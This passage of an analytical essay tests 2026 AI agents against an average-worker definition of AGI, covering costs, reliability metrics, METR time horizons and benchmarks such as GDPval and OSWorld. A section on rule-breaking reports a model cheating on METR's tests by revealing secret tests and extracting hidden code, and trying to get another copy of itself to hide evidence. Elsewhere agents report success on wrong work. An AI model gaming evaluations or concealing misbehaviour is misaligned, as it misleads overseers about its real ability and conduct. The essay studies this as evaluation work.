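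Ord put the cost of a human software engineer at $120 an hour. The agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical task lengths, but far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its horizon of an hour and a half, the task length at which it fails half the time, so each hour's worth of successful work cost about $700.

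He saw this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising along with time horizons, and that practical use would increasingly lag behind METR's trend. He also noted that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models might be too high.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies mainly to another of Ord's essays but also addresses this one. It accepts that harder tasks often need more computation each time a model does them. It objects that Ord compared only models that were the best available at release, which leaves out how quickly older abilities become cheap. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. On the mathematics test FrontierMath, for example, the cost of scoring about 27% fell to a third in eight months, or about fivefold per year.

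The newest agent may cost more per hour on the hardest tasks it can manage, even as last year's hardest tasks become much cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell fast, but that much of the progress in scores had required more expensive models.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that agents use more computation partly because they do larger tasks. People also cost more for a two-hour task than for a one-hour task. This is a good reason not to worry about a rising total bill, but it doesn't apply to Ord's hourly figures, which are already divided by task length.

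More recent prices support Epoch AI's side. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI said in November that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra was less than three months old. But these are OpenAI's own figures, and prices could rise. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing power will make the best models more expensive for work by agents, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

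If system B's price fell by a factor of five to ten each year, it would drop from $400 to the person's $40 in 12 to 17 months. B would then meet the definition under the productivity reading without any improvement in its abilities, so a verdict that includes cost needs to state its date and the prices used.

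## Whether reliability and consistency must match

Dana and Eli are bookkeepers who each process 1,000 invoices a year and get 980 right. They have the same success rate, but few employers would consider them equally good.

| Invented record for one year | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices processed correctly | 980 | 980 |
| Where the mistakes fall | All on foreign-currency invoices | Anywhere, and the same invoice might go well one day and badly the next |
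| Cost of the mistakes | 20 at $50 | 19 at $50 and one at $200,000 |
| Mistakes the bookkeeper notices and reports | 15 | None |

Dana's mistakes cost her employer $1,000, while Eli's cost $200,950, nearly all of it from one payment to a fraudster. Dana's employer can avoid her mistakes by giving the foreign-currency invoices to someone else, but Eli's employer can't plan around mistakes that could be anywhere.

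An AI system that gets 98% of invoices right has the same success rate as both bookkeepers. Whether it does the job as well as the average bookkeeper depends on how much the other differences matter. The success rate and the cost of mistakes are parts of reliability, while the day-to-day variation in Eli's work is a lack of consistency. Reporting mistakes can also reduce their cost, because an employer can often stop a wrong payment if told in time.

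A test could easily miss Eli's expensive mistake. If one invoice in 1,000 contains a ruinous mistake, a test of 100 invoices has a 90% chance of including none. Testers would need about 3,000 invoices without a ruinous mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that average accuracy on a test measures a system's capability, not its reliability. They say a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a human. Under the average-human definition, credit for such referrals needs a limit, since a bookkeeper who passes every invoice to her boss isn't doing her job. A judge could give credit only for referring cases that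 a typical job holder would also have referred.

### One success or all of them

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a common measure of consistency, which is the chance that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. Programmers often use the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes sense if automatic tests can pick out the version of the code that works. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the formulas are:

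at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all successes = pᵏ

A system that succeeds on 90% of attempts has a 99.999999% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight.

The 43% figure applies if every task is equally difficult. A system could also average 90% by always completing nine tasks in ten and never completing the tenth. It would then succeed in all eight attempts on 90% of tasks. Dana is more like this system, so her employer can learn which tasks not to give her.

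*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated runs can be used to estimate these chances only if earlier attempts don't change the conditions for later ones. Testers can restore a database after each run, but at work, an agent that cancels the wrong flight on its first attempt may leave the customer without a seat. One success in eight is therefore useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and undo the others.

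*BC-Bench* (2026), a test of programming agents on business software, reports how many tasks an agent completes in all five runs, on the grounds that engineers care more about whether an agent works when asked than whether one of many retries succeeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many studies for reporting only the success rate for one attempt, and too often estimating it from a single run.

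### Studies of repeated attempts

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive repeated testing. The team built 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. In each task, an agent deals with a simulated customer or employee who reveals some facts only if asked. The agent has to follow company policy and update the right records. Software then checks the records and fails the attempt if any change is wrong, missing or unnecessary. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

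Two smaller studies report similar measures. *IDA-Bench* (2025) tested models on data analysis, and *LOGIGEN* (2026) tested a fine-tuned model on the retail tasks of τ-bench's successor. The last column below shows the result expected if every task were equally difficult and attempts were independent.

| Test and model | One attempt | All attempts | All attempts, if tasks were equally difficult |
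|---|---|---|---|
| *IDA-Bench*, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% | 5% (3 attempts) | 1.6% |
| *LOGIGEN*, LOGIGEN-32B | 81.6% | 56.1% (4 attempts) | 44% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 attempts) | 0.0015% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 attempts) | 0.0002% |

The models fail much more on some tasks than on others, so their results are far better than the last column would suggest. But the models still differ a lot in consistency. Opus 5 is 9 points ahead of Kimi-K3 on a single attempt but 30 points ahead when all 20 attempts must succeed. About 71% of Opus 5's successes are on tasks that it completes every time, compared with 31% of Kimi-K3's. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, which would look excellent if a developer reported only that figure.

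Li and colleagues also sorted the failed attempts by main cause. On average, 80% involved trouble with tools, such as a failed lookup from which the agent didn't recover, and sometimes the agent carried on as if the step had worked. In another 10%, the agent changed the records but left them wrong, in some cases while reporting success. Such errors made up 28% of failures for OpenAI's older model o3-pro but about 2% for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Given the overall failure rates, that is 22% of all attempts for o3-pro and less than 1% for each of the newer models. The true figures may be higher, because each failure was counted under only one cause.

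Astra succeeded on 58.3% of attempts, a lower rate than Opus 5 or the much older GPT-5.4. It made many mistakes, but few were of the most worrying kind.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, assessed reliability more broadly, drawing on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess their equipment. They measured whether agents give the same results when a task is repeated, cope with changed conditions, predict their own errors, and avoid serious harm when they fail. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from two tests. These were GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the airline part of τ-bench, from which they kept 26 of 50 tasks because the rest contained errors.

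The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give a score of 1, so consistency is worth comparing only alongside the success rate.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, even though accuracy rose substantially. No model was very consistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when tools failed or data changed format, but some did worse when given reworded instructions. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

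The most recent models also broke rules less often. The most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations by severity, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A high-severity violation therefore counts four times as much as a low-severity one, whereas Eli's payment to the fraudster cost 4,000 times as much as his usual mistake. The researchers leave the severity score out of the overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare disasters.

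The study used one harness per test, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors. It also compared AI systems only with each other, so it can't show whether any of them is as reliable as the average worker.

### METR's time horizons

Success rates also depend on how long a task is. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this. METR (2026) describes its current suite as 228 tasks, up from 170 in the first version. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, these are mainly tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each AI agent attempts every task six times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, or an estimate where METR has no reliable human times. METR then fits a curve:

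chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

In METR's table from January 2026, the 50% horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. The longest horizons are very uncertain because the January suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them.

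A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate from a worker. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. It had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort the result.

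### The constant-failure-rate model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate the missing horizons, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task.

Suppose that chance is 1%. The agent completes a one-minute task 99% of the time and a two-minute task 0.99² or 98% of the time. Its success rate falls to 80% at 22 minutes, 50% at 69 minutes and 25% at 138 minutes. Every extra 69 minutes halves the success rate, so the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

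chance of success = (½)^(t ÷ h)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h × ln p ÷ ln ½

The 80% horizon is 0.223 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is 0.01005 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.0145, times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over three hours and a 99% horizon of about nine minutes.

METR's 80% horizons are shorter than they would be if models failed at a constant rate, which would make the 50% horizon about three times as long as the 80% horizon. On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 93 minutes. A comment on the forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives the ratio between its two horizons as 10.64, which puts the 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a smaller gap for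 earlier models, but their 50% horizons were still four to six times as long as their 80% horizons.

This suggests that agents fail more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant failure rate would imply. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his earlier hypothesis for this reason. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

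chance of success = (½)^((t ÷ h)ᵏ)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and usually close to 0.6.

The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates. The table applies three curves to the 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The middle row uses the average steepness of about 0.6 from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

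| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| METR's curve, average steepness | 58 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |

The two lower rows differ by a factor of about six at 99% reliability, and Ord mentions a twentyfold gap between the same types of curve in Hamilton's analysis. Hamilton found that both types fitted the data about equally well, so nobody knows how long a task these systems can complete with 99% reliability, a level Ord considers necessary for much useful work.

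Opus 4.5's 27 minutes is below all three predictions. The shortfall may be partly noise, because METR's range for the model's 50% horizon on the old suite was 110 to 1,268 minutes.

A falling failure rate may reflect differences in difficulty that task length doesn't capture, rather than an agent becoming more careful as it works. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If some short tasks are nearly impossible for an agent and some long ones are easy, its success rate will fall slowly with length even if its failure rate is constant within each task.

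A long 50% horizon doesn't guarantee reliable work on short tasks. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, METR's curve with average steepness gives a success rate of about 92% on one-hour tasks. Ord's original model would give 96%, underestimating the failure rate by half.

### How often people fail

The average-human definition requires only average human reliability, so a system that fails 8% of the time may still meet it if the average person fails at least as often, which is hard to determine.

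Kwa and colleagues have some of the best data on human reliability. Their participants, skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience, succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks that take up to about 30 seconds. This figure may overstate their reliability, because Kwa and colleagues had removed tasks that more than one person failed.

On longer tasks, experienced professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. An appendix puts the number of attempts at about 460, which would make the success rate 62%. If METR calculated the professionals' time horizon the same way it calculates a model's, it would be about 1.5 hours.

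Kwa and colleagues think that figure is artificially low. They offered bonuses for success and paid people for up to eight hours per task, but participants could earn more by guessing or giving up early on a hard task and moving on to another. An employee who gave up that easily might lose the job. Some participants also lacked the right expertise, and others may have been bored or interrupted.

The participants also lacked the background knowledge that job holders have. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems from their own software to both outside contractors and the people who maintained it. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. On one problem, a maintainer took 20 minutes and got full marks, while a contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1. If the reference group is people who do the job, the maintainers are the better comparison, and they set a higher bar than METR's usual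 participants.

The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that comparing models with people's measured reliability makes more sense than using a fixed success rate of 50% or 80%, since people also do worse on longer tasks. By this standard, GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's participants on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon was only 2.3 hours.

For Opus 4.5, the same calculation gave the 444 billion minutes in the title, or about 840,000 years. The curves for Opus 4.5 and the human participants were almost parallel, so they crossed only at an absurdly long task length. If well-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks, the figure drops to 35.9 minutes. The post warns against taking the larger number literally and concludes that METR needs better human data.

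People also seem to fail in a different pattern from AI agents. Ord gives a k of about 0.37 for humans, compared with 0.6 for agents. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would do better on very long tasks but worse on very short ones. Which of them seemed more reliable could therefore depend on the length of the tasks tested. But the human k comes from the same poorly motivated participants, some of whom may have failed at short tasks through carelessness.

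### Results obtained by breaking the rules

A success rate also depends on what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

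METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's figure. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

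Counting the cheating as success would clearly be wrong under the average-human definition. A client who orders a program needs it to work on their own data, so a developer who delivered one that only reproduces the answers to a hidden test wouldn't have done the job. METR also excluded human attempts that used forbidden AI tools when it worked out how long tasks take, so it doesn't accept cheating as success from people either.

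Leaving out the attempts in which a system cheated removes failures selectively. If the system cheats mostly on tasks it can't do honestly, the remaining tasks will be the ones it finds easier. The method also left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than a year.

Scoring cheating as failure can underestimate ability, though, because the system might have been able to do the task honestly. METR thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so a judge could repeat these tasks with an explicit ban on the shortcut. An honest success would show that the system can do the work. If it still cheated, it would fail for the same reason as an employee who ignores a direct instruction.

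Some shortcuts break a test's rules but would be acceptable at work. For example, a programmer who finds that a colleague has already written the necessary code should usually reuse it. A reasonable check is whether the client would still accept the result after learning how the worker got it. If so, the judge should fix the test instead of failing the system.

Concealment is more serious than the shortcut. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. An employer can supervise someone who reports their mistakes more easily than someone who covers them up. A system that covers up its mistakes more often than the average job holder is a worse worker, even if its visible results are good.

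### Ability or fitness for use

The case for including reliability is that employers already judge workers on it. They wouldn't consider two bookkeepers equally good just because both get the same number of invoices right, or consider a translator as good as her colleagues if every tenth contract she translates is unusable. The definition also refers to a system that "does" every job, which implies doing it consistently. Producing one perfect set of accounts shows that a system has the ability, but a bookkeeper has to produce accounts every month.

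The opposing view is that requiring human-level reliability turns a test of ability into a test of fitness for a particular use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent which succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. Its ability is the same in both cases. If an employer's tolerance for mistakes determines whether a system is AGI, the same system could pass at a marketing agency and fail at a bank. A developer might also turn a fail into a pass by adding a program that checks the work, without improving the model.

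Comparing a system with job holders doesn't require a separate threshold for every use. A system doing bookkeeping has to match the average bookkeeper's error rate, even if a particular bank would want a lower one. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, but that is a requirement for safe equipment, and a judge shouldn't apply it to a system just because such reliability would be desirable. The system can also include a program that checks its work, because the definition applies to the whole system, and companies also have people check each other's work.

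Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate attention unless accuracy is perfect. They are responding to the objection that a sufficiently capable system will be reliable anyway. When accuracy is less than perfect, two systems can have the same success rate and fail in very different ways, as Dana and Eli do.

The definition has less reason to require consistency than reliability. In some work, such as suggesting advertising slogans, a client benefits from different answers each time. People in the same job also vary, so a customer who calls twice may get different decisions from two members of staff. An AI system shouldn't fail for varying as much as a typical team does. Its variation counts against it when it makes the service worse than a typical team's, for example if it approves a refund on three calls out of five when the facts and the policy are the same.

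Copies of one system can also be so alike that they make the same mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If one of 50 bookkeepers misunderstands a new tax rule, the others may catch the mistake, but 50 copies of a model could all misunderstand it and get every client's accounts wrong at once. Testing one copy on separate invoices would give the right average error rate but miss this risk.

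The most defensible reading of "as well as" therefore compares the system with people who do the job on success rate and severity of mistakes. It also compares them on consistency and the reporting of mistakes where these affect what the client receives. A system with Dana's record matches the average bookkeeper if 20 small mistakes in 1,000 invoices is typical. A system with Eli's record matches only if the average bookkeeper also loses $200,000 about once in every 1,000 invoices.

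## Testing a system against the definition, with the systems of 2026 as the example

Suppose a company says its new model is AGI, and a judge who has already decided what the average-human definition means needs a practical test of the claim. The steps below are mostly good experimental practice, but even the best tests of AI at work leave some of them out.

### The procedure

1. Name the system, including its harness, tools and settings. Sun, Han and colleagues found in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.7 passed 13.2% of their tasks in one harness and 20.4% in another. A common mistake is to credit one system with the best results of several, so the judge should check whether the scores for different jobs come from different versions or settings. The scores that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, for example, are the highest the model reached at any effort setting, so no single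 configuration may have achieved them all.

2. State the reference group, such as people employed as bookkeepers in Britain in 2026. Testers often recruit a more impressive group than the definition requires, and the recruitment rules reveal this. For *GDPval*, OpenAI required at least four years' experience and a record of promotion, and its experts averaged 14 years. A system that loses to them might still match the average job holder.

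3. Fix the list of jobs and draw a random sample from it. Testers are tempted to choose work that is easy to grade, which produces a sample full of reports and spreadsheets but no phone calls. If the system passes 60 randomly chosen jobs out of 60, the judge can be 95% confident that it would pass at least 95% of the list. But if it would fail exactly one job on a list of 800, the sample will miss that job 92.5% of the time. To test "every", the judge should also add the jobs that look hardest for the system.

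4. Give the system and the people the same briefing. Someone who writes a perfect prompt may already have done the difficult part of the job. One way to find out is to shorten the prompt and see whether the results get worse. OpenAI tried this with GDPval, cutting the prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. People might do worse too, so they should also get the short version.

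5. Forbid human help or count it. A person who restarts a stuck agent, picks the best of four drafts or corrects the figures is doing some of the work. The warning sign is human time that nobody has recorded. GDPval's tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times faster. But checking its work took an expert another 109 minutes, and graders preferred it to the human's only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task in the other 61% of cases, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes. The whole process is then only 1.12 times faster than the expert working alone.

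6. Score blind. Removing names may not be enough, because GDPval's graders could have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. The judge can ask graders to guess which work came from the AI. If they are usually right, the scoring wasn't blind. Using a model as the grader creates a different problem. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a study of agents on desktop tasks, the same model did the tasks, played the user who answered its questions, and marked any work that needed a model's judgement.

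7. Repeat the test on both sides. If a developer reports a single score without any range, it may be the best of several runs. *AssetForge* (2026) avoids this by reporting both the first run and the average of three runs on 600 office tasks, and notes that three runs do not make 1,800 different tasks. Several people should also do each task. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test based on the work of consultants, bankers and lawyers, goes part of the way. Experts who hadn't written or reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, less than the estimated 1.70, and their attempts exposed minor faults in a tenth of the tasks.

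8. Combine the results by a rule chosen in advance. Once the scores are in, almost anyone can find a rule that gives the verdict they want. One sign of this is a headline that switches from completed tasks to average scores, and another is "every job" turning into "most jobs" after a bad result. Publishing the rule before the test makes such changes obvious.

For one job, the judge could have the system and 20 job holders do the same three days' work and ask graders to rank the results. A system exactly as good as the median job holder would beat between 6 and 14 of the 20 about 96% of the time, so beating only nine isn't good evidence that it is below average. The judge could fail the system if it beats five or fewer, then retest that job in case the result was bad luck. With 60 jobs, this would take 3,600 days of human work, or about $1.1 million at $300 a day, plus the cost of grading.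 A company that develops such models could easily afford that, but a university department might struggle to.

### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed a test that covers several of these steps at once. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work, which the subject does not see in advance. For example, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator, have it take calls, and give it feedback along the way. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

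Ng objects that most existing tests use questions fixed in advance. Developers end up tuning their models to these questions, at least indirectly, and each test covers only a narrow range of abilities. If the job is unannounced, developers can't tune a model for it specifically. The training period also gives both sides the same briefing and tests whether the system can learn, an ability Altman's definition seems to require.

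Ng sets the bar at a skilled human, so a system could fail his test and still meet the average-human definition. A system could also pass the test as a call-centre operator but be very bad at bookkeeping, because Ng doesn't specify how many jobs it must pass. A judge who chooses the job freely might unintentionally pick one that suits the system. Drawing jobs at random from a fixed list would prevent this, and the details of the work could still stay secret.

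A judge who trains the subject for days will probably realise whether it is a machine, especially after hearing it speak, so somebody else should grade the results, such as how many callers' problems the subject solved. With these changes, Ng's test would test whole jobs better than any of the published benchmarks discussed below, though it would be much slower.

### The claims of September 2026

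OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Anyone checking such claims must therefore choose a definition and ask whether they would be true under it.

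The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed. It concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. Two of the older proposals are Turing's imitation game, which requires human-like conversation, and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain. For both, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

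Unlike Brockman's and Huang's statements, one test on the list has a pass mark that both sides would know in advance. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and specified that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Ten tasks can't represent every computer-based job, however.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. Even if the proof is correct, it is weak evidence that Astra could have found it.

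OpenAI sells Astra, and Nvidia sells the chips that run such models, so both companies benefit if people believe that AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition can be correct even if its author profits from the verdict, but that it is less suitable as a public standard, like a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. Sceptics can also prefer a particular verdict: Ng wrote that it would be good if every system failed his test, because this would reduce the hype.

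Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that researchers who gave more explicit reasons still disagreed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because mastering language lets a system attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. Ben Goertzel, one of the field's pioneers, has used Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark.

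None of these arguments shows whether Astra meets the average-human definition. A system can attempt a wide range of tasks without doing them as well as a worker would, and the definition sets no limit on training data. Goertzel's experience is even consistent with Astra meeting the definition, since a system could match the average worker at every job without doing anything an expert couldn't.

Independent scores don't set Astra apart from its competitors either. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models from many companies, found Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on both of its main indices. If general benchmark scores are enough to make Astra AGI, then Fable 5.1 is AGI too.

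### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

The definition is about jobs, so tests based on paid computer work are more relevant than the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, METR's time horizons or the ability scores of Hendrycks and colleagues. GDPval, one of the best known of these tests, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals based the tasks on work they had done, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and rank several unlabelled results, one of them by a human.

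In 2025, graders judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as a human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Two equally good workers would each win half the time if there were no ties, so the model was close to the experts' level. The 47.6% includes ties, so it slightly overstates how close the model was.

The grading is also fairly noisy, since two experts agree only 71% of the time. OpenAI had other experts re-rate tasks where GPT-5 had lost to the human. In 23% of these ratings, they preferred GPT-5's work. In about 29% they considered it bad or worse, and in about 3% catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Catastrophic results therefore make up roughly 2% of all GPT-5's work. Judging whether GPT-5 is worse than a person in this respect would require rating the humans' losing work in the same way.

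GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software or having a lot of unwritten knowledge. OpenAI's announcement of Astra doesn't include a GDPval score. Opus 4.1 has had several successors, so its 47.6% is best treated as a minimum for current models.

Models do much worse on the *Remote Labor Index*, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers who use the marketplace Upwork. The projects include work in architecture, product design, video and game development. On average, a project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633. Evaluators judge whether the AI system's version is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

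The highest automation rate was 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates for three newer models: 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Neither source gives a score for Astra.

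There is no score for the average freelancer either. Each human version counts as a success because it sets the standard, and the freelancers chose which past projects to sell to the researchers. If a second freelancer worked from the same brief, a client would sometimes reject the result, so the average freelancer would score below 100%. But they would be very unlikely to score as low as 16%, because a freelancer rejected by five clients out of six would soon run out of work.

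Models probably do better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index partly because GDPval's tasks are about a quarter as long. GDPval's graders preferred models' work most often on tasks that take people under two hours. The Remote Labor Index also includes more design, audio and video work. It excludes projects that require contact with people and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

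Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed these two tests and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI. They expect systems with higher scores to be more useful, but they consider the tasks too well-defined and self-contained for a high score to imply that AI can do whole jobs. So a low score is stronger evidence that a system doesn't meet the definition than a high score is that it does. A system that can't complete a project when someone has written the brief and collected the files is unlikely to do better without that help.

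### Why 72.6% and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 are not comparable

OpenAI reports that Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long desktop tasks such as filing an expense claim. Claude Opus 4.8 has a published score of 20.6%. The two scores are not directly comparable, because Astra's includes credit for unfinished tasks, while Opus 4.8's counts only tasks it completed in full.

*OSWORLD 2.0* explains that the graders check the final state of the computer against about 27 checkpoints per task. Suppose an agent gets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints right on every task. Its partial score is 96%, but it hasn't completed any tasks. Another agent might complete 73% of the tasks and get nothing right on the rest, so its partial score and completion rate are both 73%. An agent with a partial score of 72.6% could therefore have completed anywhere from none of the tasks to 72.6% of them.

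Other models' results don't provide a reliable way to convert one score into the other:

| Model | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, offline tasks only | 72.6% | Not given in OpenAI's announcement |

GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completes far fewer tasks. Astra's result also comes from a later version of the test and covers only tasks that work without the internet. The fairest comparison in OpenAI's figures is with Claude Opus 5, which has a partial score of 70.2% on the same tasks, so Astra leads by only 2.4 percentage points.

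The share of completed tasks is closer to what an employer cares about, since an expense claim with the wrong amount may be worse than none. But people make mistakes too, and someone who gets each checkpoint right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 0.99²⁷, or 76%, of tasks with 27 checkpoints. Two people worked through each task to check that it was solvable, which doesn't show how often a typical office worker would get everything right.

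A system can also cause damage while completing a task. For example, an agent could upload a software project as instructed but leak a secret access key in one of the files. OSWorld 2.0 checks separately for such side effects on some tasks. A judge should do the same, because a human worker who leaked the company's keys while finishing a job wouldn't have done it well.

### AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam

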